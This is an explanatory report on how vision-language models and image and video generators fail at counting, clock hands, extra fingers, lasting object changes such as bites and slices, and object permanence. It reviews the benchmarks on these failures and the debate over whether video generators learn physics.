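*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy on four-option questions was 91.6% for the originals and 49.5% for the altered images. In 77% of the errors on altered images, the model gave the usual number. Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. These scores are much higher than those Vo and colleagues reported, but the questions offered a choice of answers and many of the changes were larger, so the difference doesn't show how much models improved between the two studies.

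Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the researchers had removed something, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers had added something.

Warning the models that some images had been altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the subject harder to recognise, had the same effect. Switching on reasoning in four open models added 3.8 points, a much smaller gain than in letter counting. Spelling out a word separates its letters, but writing about a picture doesn't give the model a closer view. In a transcript from *CDH-Bench* (2026), a model repeatedly counts six fingers on a hand, retracts the count and starts again, and its answer is marked wrong.

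When given tools to crop and enlarge pictures, o4-mini used them on only about 30% of Vo and colleagues' questions, and it answered 51.6% of those correctly. Because the model chose when to use the tools, those questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

### Failures on ordinary scenes

Altered animals are rare, so these tests don't show how well a model interprets the pictures it normally receives. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 current models on 522 questions about ordinary photographs and silent videos. The questions are about things the images imply but do not show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.6%.

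The researchers classified the causes of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 of the models. They attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the picture doesn't show and 5% to reasoning. A perception failure might be misjudging an object's size or which way a person is facing. A reasoning failure is drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

The boundary between the first two categories is debatable. The most common cause of failure, at 21%, was missing a decisive visual cue, which the researchers counted as a failure to infer what is not shown. If it is counted as a perception failure instead, perception accounts for about 74% of failures. Either way, the models rarely failed because they reasoned badly from a correct reading of the scene.

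When at least five models failed a task, they also tended to fail for the same reason, which accounted for a median of 80% of the failures. The questions probably explain part of this overlap, since the obvious way to get the parking question wrong is to misjudge the size of the gap. But the overlap is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as strong evidence that they have read a picture correctly.

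Unlike questions about the altered animals, questions about these scenes can't be answered from general knowledge. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%. The benchmark therefore shows that perception is still a common weakness, but not how often models fail because they expect the typical case.

### Do people make the same mistake?

People also see what they expect, especially at a glance. Vo and colleagues showed their animal pictures to 78 people, each of whom saw every picture for the same fixed time. The table gives the results for altered animals.

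| Viewing time | People | Correct | Usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 18 | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 16 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| 1 second | 28 | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 seconds | 16 | 93.8% | 5.0% |

The objection is partly right, because when people had only a fifth of a second to look, about two thirds of their mistakes came from answering with the usual number. But they corrected themselves once they had more time. The models had the whole picture throughout, and neither warnings nor extra reasoning brought them close to the human score.

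The groups were small, but each score reflects how individuals answered. *CounterCount* instead reports a human score of 97.5% on altered images based on the majority answer of 25 people for each image, which hides individual errors. If each person had a 75% chance of being right and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

### A wine glass filled to the brim

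Vo and colleagues ran into the same problem with drawing when they made their test images. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four.

A well-known example is the wine glass. Users ask for one filled to the brim, and the generator draws one that is partly full. An invented training collection shows how this could happen. Suppose it contains 1,000 photographs of wine glasses, of which 990 are about a third full and ten are full to the brim. Every caption reads "a glass of wine". The caption then says nothing about the level:

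p(full | "a glass of wine") = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

When noise hides the whole image, a diffusion model has only the caption to predict from. If training penalises squared error, the best prediction for a patch just below the rim is an average of the photographs, which is 99% empty glass and 1% wine. The first pass therefore pushes the picture towards a low level of wine, and later passes add details that fit.

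For the prompt "a glass of wine", this is correct behaviour, because most people who ask for one want an ordinary serving. The problem arises when the user adds "filled to the brim". None of the 1,000 captions contains those words, so the model has never had to connect them with the level in a wine glass. Now suppose that someone rewrites the captions to state the level:

p(full | "a glass of wine filled to the brim") = 10 / 10 = 100%

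The photographs are the same and full glasses are just as rare, but the model can now learn what the words mean from ten examples. More photographs with the old caption would not have added any such examples.

If the collection contained no full wine glasses, even detailed captions could not show the model what one looks like. It would have to learn "filled to the brim" from cups and bathtubs and apply it to wine. Otherwise it may produce the nearest familiar case, as video generators may also do with unfamiliar motion. Even cups can be difficult. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) includes a cup filled to the brim with hot coffee among its examples of prompts that commercial image generators fail on.

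### Clocks that show ten past ten

Clocks are easier to test because anyone can measure the angles of the hands. Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, so image generators plausibly learned to draw that time from product photographs. A typical caption for such a photograph would not include the time, just as "a glass of wine" does not include how full the glass is.

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current image models on 7 October 2026 to draw three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, 74% of the clocks showed 10:10. When it gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, 25% still showed 10:10, and all three clocks were right in only 34% of images. That figure was 30% when the prompt described the position of each hand in words. For the 18 models that could accept a drawing of the three dials, attaching one raised it to 75%.

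The table gives results for ten of the models. The last three columns show how many of nine images had all three clocks right.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time requested | Times in digits | Hands described in words | Drawing attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 of 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 21 of 27 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
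| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.3 | 27 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT models and Seedream 5 Pro passed every test with digits, including another 18 images each on a second platform. Grok Imagine 2.0 and Nano Banana 2.1 came close. Eleven of the 20 models never got all three clocks right from digits on the first platform.

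A strong tendency to draw 10:10 does not by itself explain these failures. Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 almost every time the prompt gave no time, yet it followed every request in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 but failed all nine requests. Converting a time into two angles is a separate ability that a model also needs. MAI Image 2.5 got all nine images right when it had a drawing to follow, so it could evidently draw the hands in other positions.

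In an earlier trial, six images had the requested time written on the dial, for instance in the date window, but the hands still showed 10:10. These generators had received the time intact but hadn't turned it into hand positions. With some misspelt signs, by contrast, the generator hadn't received the spelling intact.

Two AI models read the clocks without knowing which times the prompts had requested. They agreed on 96% of the clocks, but vision-language models often misread clocks, and Cazzaniga had not yet had people check a sample of the agreed readings. If both models tended to misread clocks as showing the typical 10:10, the study would overstate the problem. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026), which used a different set of readings, also found that image generators tend to draw 10:10. Although the requested times varied, 26%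 of clocks from Flux.1, 34% from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48% from Flux.2 and 47% from a version of Nano Banana showed 10:10.

### Hands with extra fingers

An extra finger is a different kind of error, because the generator has departed from the typical case. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) counts any generated hand with six or more fingers as a mistake because real photographs almost never show one. It does not apply this rule to hands with fewer than five, since some fingers may be hidden.

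Image generators may draw the wrong number of fingers partly because photographs show anywhere from none to five on a hand, depending on the pose, and a caption such as "a woman waving" doesn't mention the number. A generator can learn that a finger usually has another beside it without learning to stop at five, so each finger may look right even when the total is wrong. This explanation is plausible but untested here. Cazzaniga's results for clocks don't show which of the models tested now draw hands or full wine glasses correctly.

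A vision-language model may also misread such pictures. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of a model that reported five fingers on a six-fingered hand. The image of a hand directly activated the concept of five, and the researchers found no feature for six. They leave open whether the vision encoder failed to represent the extra finger clearly or the rest of the model ignored it. In either case, a developer who used this model to check generated hands would miss extra fingers.

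## Eating and other lasting changes in generated video

Object state is the condition an object is in at a given moment, such as whole, bitten, broken or full. A picture of a wine glass has to show only one level of wine, but a video of someone eating a cookie has to show the cookie whole before the bite and bitten in every frame afterwards. Eating changes the cookie's state permanently, and the lips hide the change as it happens.

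Generated video therefore also has to respect object permanence, the fact that objects continue to exist when they are out of view. The part of the cookie behind the lips still exists, and what happens to it there determines what the video should show when the hand comes down again.

### What must hold during one bite

When someone bites into food, the hand, mouth and food all touch, and each has to respond to the others. The table describes one bite of a cookie.

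| Moment | What must hold | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The hand holds the cookie | The cookie is whole, and the fingers rest on its surface | A piece is missing before the bite, or the fingers merge with the cookie |
| The cookie reaches the mouth | The lips part and the teeth touch the cookie | The cookie passes through the lips, or the person chews without touching it |
| The teeth close | One piece comes off behind the lips | The cookie stays in one piece, or all of it vanishes |
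| The hand comes down | The gap is where the teeth were and about as wide as the bite | The cookie has no bite mark, or has one in the wrong place |
| The person chews | The piece is in the mouth and nowhere else | The jaw works on nothing, or the piece is back on the cookie |
| The video continues | The gap keeps its shape and grows only with another bite | The cookie becomes whole again, or the gap changes shape |

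The last row covers most of the video. At 24 frames per second, an eight-second video has 192 frames. If the bite comes after two seconds, the remaining 144 frames must all show the same gap, even if the hand turns the cookie.

With a plate of spaghetti, the requirement concerns amounts:

on the plate + on the fork + in the mouth + swallowed = amount at the start

Unless someone adds food or drops some back, the total on the plate and fork can never rise.

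A diffusion model that refines all frames together keeps no such record. In most footage, an object looks the same from one frame to the next, so the model can usually predict its appearance by keeping it constant. To show someone biting a cookie, the model has to keep the cookie's colour and size constant but change its outline once and never change it back.

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) suggests two more reasons for physical errors in generated video. Training rewards a model for reproducing how things look but doesn't separately require it to obey physical constraints. Internet video also contains many common motions and film-style edits but few clear views of physical interactions. For instance, a clip that cuts from a full plate to an empty one never shows how the food disappeared. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them by changing how a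 model was trained.

### The spaghetti test

The best-known test of eating dates from March 2023, when a Reddit user posted a video of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. The user made it with ModelScope, an early text-to-video model, by joining ten separately generated segments of about two seconds each. Smith's face warped, and the pasta and his mouth blended together. The segments were too short to show whether the plate was emptying.

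OpenAI's February 2024 report on Sora listed lasting changes, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas and bite marks in a burger, among the model's emerging abilities. It also listed eating and shattering glass among the model's limitations. The report gave no success rate, so it doesn't show whether Sora usually got these changes right.

Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generated sound along with the picture. In a widely shared spaghetti clip, the face and movements were convincing, but the pasta crunched. The model may have added crunching because it is a typical eating sound, even though pasta is soft. *BRITE* (2026), a test of 500 generated videos of impossible scenes, found a related weakness. The models often produced good sound that suited the scene but had trouble matching it to particular actions.

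People repeated the spaghetti test with Seedance 2.0, which the Chinese company ByteDance released in February 2026. By then, realistic faces and movements were no longer unusual. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, Seedance 2.0 had the highest overall score of 11 models on a benchmark of reasoning in video. It scored only 39.8, though no open model exceeded 17.9.

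The spaghetti test is a good way to see whether a generator can keep a familiar face stable and make a mouth, a hand and a fork move together. The improvement since 2023 is obvious to anyone who compares the clips. But viewers rarely check how much pasta is left, which would require comparing the plate in the first and last frames and counting the forkfuls in between.

Spaghetti also makes errors hard to see, because a tangled heap has no definite outline. A viewer can tell at once that a bitten cookie has become whole again, but might not notice that a plate holds as much spaghetti after three forkfuls as before. The posted clips are hand-picked single examples with different prompts and lengths, so they don't show how often the models succeed.

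### Slicing, peeling and mashing

Researchers have studied preparing food more systematically than eating it. *OSCBench* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six video generators on 1,120 prompts, such as "A man is slicing apple in the kitchen." The prompts were based on actions and ingredients from instructional cooking videos. Three people rated each of 140 videos per model on a five-point scale.

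The raters judged separately whether the video showed the right object, the right action and the right end state. They also rated consistency, or whether the object changed smoothly, without reversals or parts appearing from nowhere. The published scores appear to be the ratings divided by five, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score.

| Model | Object | Action | End state | Consistency |
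|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.786 | 0.748 |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 0.900 | 0.826 | 0.726 | 0.726 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.842 | 0.616 | 0.560 | 0.668 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.902 | 0.656 | 0.524 | 0.608 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.826 | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.510 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.734 | 0.518 | 0.380 | 0.428 |

Veo 3.1 Fast gives the clearest evidence of a specific problem with lasting changes. It usually showed the right action, scoring 0.908, but scored 0.786 for the result. The weaker models often failed to show the action properly, so their wrong end states are less surprising.

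When asked for a video of a man slicing an apple, three of the models never cut it into pieces. Wan 2.2 cut the apple halfway and then showed it uncut, the same error as a bitten cookie becoming whole again. Veo 3.1 Fast sliced it but added an extra chunk in the final frame. Across the benchmark, the models did better on rolling and heating than on peeling, coating and pressing, where the hands have to work closely with the food or the change is subtle.

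To test whether the models relied on familiar combinations, Han and colleagues included 20 unusual scenarios, such as peeling berries. All six models scored lower on these than on ordinary ones, but only by 0.01 to 0.10, and each model's score came from 20 videos. The researchers call this the most severe drop in their results, but it is small compared with the differences between models, so unfamiliar combinations explain little of the overall failure. The combinations may also have been less unusual in the generators' training data than in cooking videos.

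The prompts averaged nine words and named the action without describing its result, so more detailed prompts might help. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) sets out rules for such prompts. They must describe the food at each stage (whole, bitten, partially consumed) and plates that start full and end partly empty, and the end state must not appear in the first frame. Testing a generator on the same scenes with short and detailed prompts would show how much of the problem comes from failing to infer the result and how much from failing to draw it.

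### Physical errors in selected scenes

*Physion-Eval* covers a wider range of physical processes. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,486 real video clips. The third-person clips came from a collection sorted into 17 physical phenomena in mechanics, heat and optics. The researchers removed crowded scenes, clips with several shots and clips with the wrong physics label, then balanced the collection so that no phenomenon dominated. The first-person clips showed kitchen actions such as cutting, pouring and folding, but the list of actions doesn't include eating.

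Five generators received the first frame of each real clip and a caption, and produced 12,718 videos from them. The researchers trained 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees to find physical errors. Two annotators examined each video independently, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The table shows the share of videos with at least one error.

| Model | Third-person | First-person |
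|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 93.5% |

The published counts for the models add up to about 11,000 videos, so the rates don't cover the full set.

The researchers chose these scenes because each contains a visible physical process, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. A sunset, for example, is much easier to generate, and the researchers included sunsets among their examples of convincing results. They also balanced the phenomena, so rare ones carry as much weight as common ones. A video counts toward the rates if it contains a single error, even a barely noticeable one.

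The errors had an average severity of just over 3 on a scale that goes up to 5, so they were not mostly trivial. But the study gives no comparable error rate for real clips examined by the same annotators, so it is hard to tell how many errors people would report in real footage if asked to look for them.

In the third-person videos, the most common errors were abrupt changes in an object's appearance and implausible materials or states. The first-person videos also often had abrupt changes, along with objects that appeared, vanished or turned into something else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors are concentrated in scenes with a lot of contact and irreversible change. In one example, a hydraulic press crushed an object, which then partly recovered its shape. In others, a dropped plate stayed intact and pieces of cut food merged.

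This conclusion fits the difficulty with eating, but the researchers based it on examples and don't report how much more often errors occurred in such scenes than in others. They found that untrained viewers noticed errors most readily in first-person scenes of deformation, breaking and mixing. However, they had selected those generated clips because they contained clear errors, so the result doesn't show which scenes have errors most often.

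### AI models as judges of video

Checking thousands of videos by hand is slow, so developers would like AI models to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on the clips they had selected for clear errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the errors in 74.4% of the third-person clips and 90.1% of the first-person ones.

A judge could avoid such misses by calling every video unrealistic. To prevent this, the researchers mixed in an equal number of real clips and calculated

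J = r − g,

where r is the percentage of real clips that the judge called realistic and g is the percentage of generated clips. A judge that treats both kinds alike scores 0.

| Judge | Third-person | First-person |
|---|---|---|
| 16 untrained viewers, range across generators | 24.9 to 37.1 | 48.4 to 61.8 |
| Best result from any AI judge | 19.1 | 9.8 |

People did much better on first-person clips. On third-person clips, their advantage was smaller, and their own scores were modest. They accepted real clips only 25 to 37 percentage points more often than generated ones, even though every generated clip contained what the researchers considered a clear error.

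Neither more frames nor reasoning helped the AI judges much. Gemini 3.0 Pro's J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 13.7 to 8.1 when it received ten frames per second instead of one. Reasoning before answering added about two points at most for the models tested. The researchers suggest that the models' vision encoders may miss brief visual details, which reasoning can't then recover.

OSCBench provides further evidence of this weakness. Human raters gave the six generators consistency scores from 0.428 to 0.748, whereas GPT-5.2's scores ranged only from 0.658 to 0.730. GPT-5.2 gave its highest consistency score to HunyuanVideo, which people ranked second from last. Averaged across all the criteria, its scores ranked the models in the same order as people's did, so an automatic judge may be adequate for comparing generators overall but still miss whether a sliced apple stays sliced.

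### Changes that continue out of view

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether video generators continue a process while it is hidden. Each of the 225 tasks in its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, begins with an image and an instruction that starts a process, such as pouring water into a cup. Partway through, an object blocks the view or the lights go out. For generators that accept camera directions, the camera turns away and then back. If water was still pouring during the interruption, the cup should be fuller when it reappears.

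In a Veo 3 clip that accompanies the blog post *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a cereal box briefly hides a cup, which is empty again when it reappears. In another, an air mattress stops deflating when the lights go out, although Veo 3 could show it deflating with the lights on. A rectangular sponge becomes round behind a sheet of cardboard.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each process had progressed, whether it looked physically plausible and whether the scene stayed coherent. A video succeeded only if it passed all three tests. The table gives the results for six of the models, in percentages.

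| Model | Progress | Physics | Coherence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| Genie 3 (camera turns away) | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay (camera turns away) | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |

The physics and coherence scores would be misleading by themselves. A frozen scene is coherent, and the physics test was designed to ignore missing changes. HY-WorldPlay therefore scored well on both even though none of the processes in its videos continued.

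When nothing interrupted the view, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro continued the process in 84.6% of videos on average and passed all three tests in 46.2%. With an interruption, the paper reports averages of 17.4% and 12.4%. These don't match the two models' separate results in the table, but both sets of figures show a large drop. Ma and colleagues infer that the models have some knowledge of how the processes unfold but can't apply it when the intervening frames give no information about them. The models were unreliable even with an uninterrupted view, failing at least one test in more than half of the videos.

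Generators with camera control were especially likely to freeze the scene. When they did continue a process, they often did not turn the camera as instructed. Genie 3, for example, kept the camera on a rocket launch although the user had directed it to the right. Ma and colleagues suggest that the training data is responsible. These models learn camera movement partly from computer-rendered scenes in which nothing else moves, so they may associate a turning camera with a static world.

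Giving a generator a memory of earlier frames doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The memory helps keep unchanged objects consistent, but it can also lead the generator to show an object as it was before, when it should have changed. In a video generated by VMem, a model with such a memory, the camera turned away from a ball that should have rolled downhill. When the camera returned, the scene matched the original, with the ball still in its starting position.

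The exact percentages are uncertain because Gemini was the judge. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a judge can rate whether an object's reappearance looks natural, but can't verify where the object should have moved while it was hidden. It makes the same objection to two later benchmarks, WRBench and MemoBench. The objection is stronger for a rolling ball than for a cup that should be fuller.

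Ma and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 180 videos. The judge agreed with individual annotators 79.5% of the time on whether a process had progressed, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other (74.7%). With this much disagreement, small differences between models don't mean much, but the disagreement is unlikely to explain a fall in progress from 84.6% to 17.4%.

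### Training for object permanence

In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how models handle hidden objects through specialised training. A world model is an internal representation of a situation and how it changes that can be used to predict new cases. Whether video generators have one is disputed, but the training can be assessed without settling that question.

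The researchers built WROP, a collection of 150 programs that create short animations. Ninety of the programs test object permanence with objects that pass behind screens, disappear into tunnels or move inside containers. The other 60 test solidity, the fact that objects can't pass through each other. In one, a ball rolls towards a barrier with a hole half the ball's width and should stop at the barrier.

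Each program produced 10,000 training animations with different colours, lighting and arrangements, for a total of 1.5 million. The researchers used them to fine-tune Cosmos3-Nano, a video model from the chip company Nvidia, and called the result PWM-WROP. During training, the model received the first half of each animation and learned to generate the second half, in which the important event takes place.

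They then gave 300 new animations to PWM-WROP and 13 other models. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which models had made them. The researchers converted these judgements into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the standard scale, a model with a lead of d points should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Model | How it uses the clip | Elo rating | Share of comparisons won |
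|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Regenerates the scene | 1723.6 | 77.9% |
| MiniMax H3 | Regenerates the scene | 1723.6 | 77.9% |
| PWM-WROP | Continues the clip | 1679.5 | 73.1% |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates the scene | 1649.6 | 69.6% |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the clip | 1457.0 | 44.2% |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continues the clip | 1453.4 | 43.1% |

PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip from where it stops. Its lead of 222.5 points over Grok Imagine implies that it would win about 78% of their direct comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Seven of the other models edit the supplied clip frame by frame. According to the researchers, such models cannot show events that happen after the clip ends, so beating them is weak evidence of object permanence.

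PWM-WROP did best with hidden objects. It ranked first when a screen moved across stationary objects, and third in both the moving-object and container tests. In one test, it correctly brought three coloured balls out of parallel tunnels, whereas Gemini Omni Flash added a fourth. In another, a ball lay under one of three cups on a turntable. After half a turn, PWM-WROP lifted the correct cup, but Seedance 2.5 lifted the one that had moved into that cup's original position.

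On solidity tasks, it ranked second when an object's support disappeared, fifth with barriers and eighth with collisions. These rankings are imprecise because each model took part in only about 5 to 14 comparisons per type of task.

The study shows that a model trained on these animations can perform well on similar ones, but it gives little evidence of how well the model generalises. The 300 test animations came from the same 150 programs as the training data, and none of the other models had trained on that data. The study also didn't test the original Cosmos3-Nano, so it can't directly compare the model before and after training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't credit the trained model's lead to training alone, because the models' architectures differ. Testing both versions of Cosmos3-Nano on types of scene left out of the training would give a clearer answer.

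Success on WROP also might not carry over to eating. The raters had to check that hidden objects did not change in colour, shape or number, but a cookie should change shape when someone bites it, even though the mouth hides part of it. Training a generator to keep hidden objects unchanged could even make it more likely to leave a bitten cookie whole. None of these benchmarks reports a separate error rate for biting food, so they can't show how often current generators still make this error.

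## Whether video generators learn the laws of physics

Video generators still produce clips in which sliced apples become whole again, but some researchers think they are learning how the physical world works. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chip company Nvidia, called OpenAI's Sora "a data-driven physics engine" in a post quoted in TechFinitive's *What is Sora?* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”* that Sora is at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, which is different from how it works. Deciding between these views requires defining what a generator would have to learn.

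### What a world model is

A world model consists of a state, which describes a situation at one moment, and a rule for how the state changes. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video generators learn such rules, and their project page gives a formal version:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + δ F(zₜ)

Iₜ = R(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the state at frame t, such as the position and speed of each object, and δ is the time between frames. F is the physical law, and R draws the state as an image, Iₜ. If a ball rolls at 2 metres per second and the camera takes 20 frames per second, F moves the ball 0.1 metres per frame and leaves its speed unchanged.

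A video generator has a world model if its internal values represent the state and it applies the right rule even to states that were not in its training data. A physics engine, the software that moves objects in computer games, also has a state and a rule, but programmers supply both. According to Marcus, the engine starts with a list of objects and their locations, calculates how they change and then renders a view of them.

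| | State | Rule for change | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics engine | An explicit list of objects | Written by programmers | Wherever the equations hold |
| World model | Internal values | Learned from data | In familiar and new cases |
| Realistic appearance alone | Not needed | Similarity to earlier footage | Close to familiar footage |

The newsletter article *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* uses the example of a joke to illustrate the difference between the last two rows. Predicting that a joke will make someone smile is a different ability from drawing the smile.

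Some definitions of a world model are stricter. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a physical world model to have comprehensive knowledge of the world, which would exclude a system that handles balls correctly and liquids badly. In robotics and control theory, a world model usually has an explicit state, and an agent uses the model to practise actions before taking them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that video generators work very differently. But a generator without an explicit state could still have learned an implicit one, so researchers have to test it on new cases to find out.

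### The argument from prediction

The case for world models in video generators has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Predicting video well requires representing objects and the laws that govern them.
2. Video generators predict video well.
3. Therefore, video generators represent objects and the laws that govern them.

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against the first premise. Supporters argue that predicting the next frame requires knowing how objects move, that they fall down instead of up, and that juice changes the colour of water. They also point to language models, which learned grammar just by predicting text. Sceptics reply that a model can produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns. They add that a model trained only on video can't intervene in the world, as a child does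 with a toy, so it has great difficulty telling causes from coincidences.

The argument works only if "well" means the same thing in both premises. If it means producing plausible continuations of familiar scenes, the second premise is believable, but the first is doubtful because imitation might be enough. If it means getting any scene right, including unfamiliar ones, the first premise is much more convincing, but the second needs evidence. Experiments by Kang and colleagues are relevant to the first premise in the weaker sense of "well", and a benchmark by Motamed and colleagues is relevant to the second premise in the stronger sense.

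### Simulated balls at untrained speeds

Researchers don't know exactly what commercial generators trained on, so they can't be sure which cases are new to the generators. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own diffusion models on videos from a two-dimensional simulator. The videos showed plain shapes moving at constant speed, colliding without losing energy or following the curved path of a thrown ball. The models received the first three frames and generated the rest. The researchers then measured each ball's speed in the generated frames and compared it with the speed in the simulator.

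Within the range covered in training, larger models and more data reduced the error in all three kinds of motion. For constant speed, the error fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. The simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010 when measured the same way, so the larger model was almost as accurate as the method could detect.

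Kang and colleagues tried an even larger model on constant-speed motion, but it did no better outside the training range. To find out what the models were doing instead of applying the law, the researchers trained one on balls moving left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, then tested it at speeds between 1.0 and 2.5.

Suppose a test ball moves at a speed of 1.5, with one unit of time between frames, and the model receives the first three frames. By the law of inertia, the ball should keep its speed, but a model that imitates the slowest ball from training will speed it up to 2.5.

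| Frame | Correct position | Position if the model imitates the slowest training ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (given) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (given) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 (given) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

These positions are invented, but the model's real errors also went towards the speeds it had trained on. A second model trained on both the videos and their mirror images, in which the balls moved from right to left. It sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction immediately after the given frames. In the example, the ball would go from 3.0 back to 0.5. No training video showed a ball turning round by itself, and the law is only that a ball keeps going as before.

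Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, meaning the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. What counts as closest is less clear. A ball moving right at 2.5 is closer in velocity to the test ball than one moving left at 2.5, so similarity in velocity alone can't explain why the model reversed the ball.

The models did much better on cases that lay between training examples. When the training speeds covered only 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, balls that started at speeds in the large gap drifted away from those speeds, but with a smaller gap the models got most of them right. In collisions, the models also handled untrained combinations of speeds if trained combinations surrounded them, but their errors became large when the combination lay outside the trained region. A test that only covers cases between training examples could therefore make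 a model seem to have learned the law.

### What the models imitate first

Kang and colleagues compared colour, size, speed and shape in pairs to investigate what determines which example a model imitates. They trained each model on two combinations and then tested it on the other two.

| Training videos | Test video | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls and blue squares | Blue ball | A blue square |
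| Slow red balls and fast blue balls | Slow blue ball | A blue ball moving much too fast |
| Small red balls and large blue balls | Colours and sizes swapped | The right colour, with a slightly wrong size |

The generators always preserved colour in these tests. They combined size and speed well, with size slightly more stable at extreme values, and they changed shape to preserve any of the other three. The order of priority was therefore colour, size, speed, shape. A generator that follows this order will keep a cookie brown more reliably than it keeps the outline of a bite.

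The researchers suggest that the order depends on how much of the picture has to change. Turning a blue ball red changes nearly every pixel in it, whereas turning it into a square mostly changes the corners. They tested this with blue balls and red rings. Filling in a ring to make a ball also changes many pixels, so colour should lose its advantage over shape. It did, with red rings turning into either red balls or blue rings. The order is therefore not fixed and could differ for real objects with textures and shadows.

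### How far the small models speak for large ones

Commercial generators train on far more varied footage than coloured shapes, so more of the scenes users request will resemble the training data or combine familiar elements. Kang and colleagues' third set of tests is therefore the most relevant to these generators. Each video showed a red ball and objects of four types, chosen from eight, falling and colliding, which allowed 70 combinations of types. The researchers kept ten combinations for testing and trained their largest model on some or all of the other 60.

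| Combinations in training | Physically wrong videos, trained combinations | Physically wrong videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The model trained on six combinations saw each example ten times as often as the one trained on 60, so the improvement came from variety, not from more training. Size mattered too, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong. The models could also combine separate events. After seeing a ball bounce off a wall while a square stood still, and a square slide while the ball stood still, one model correctly generated both movements at once.

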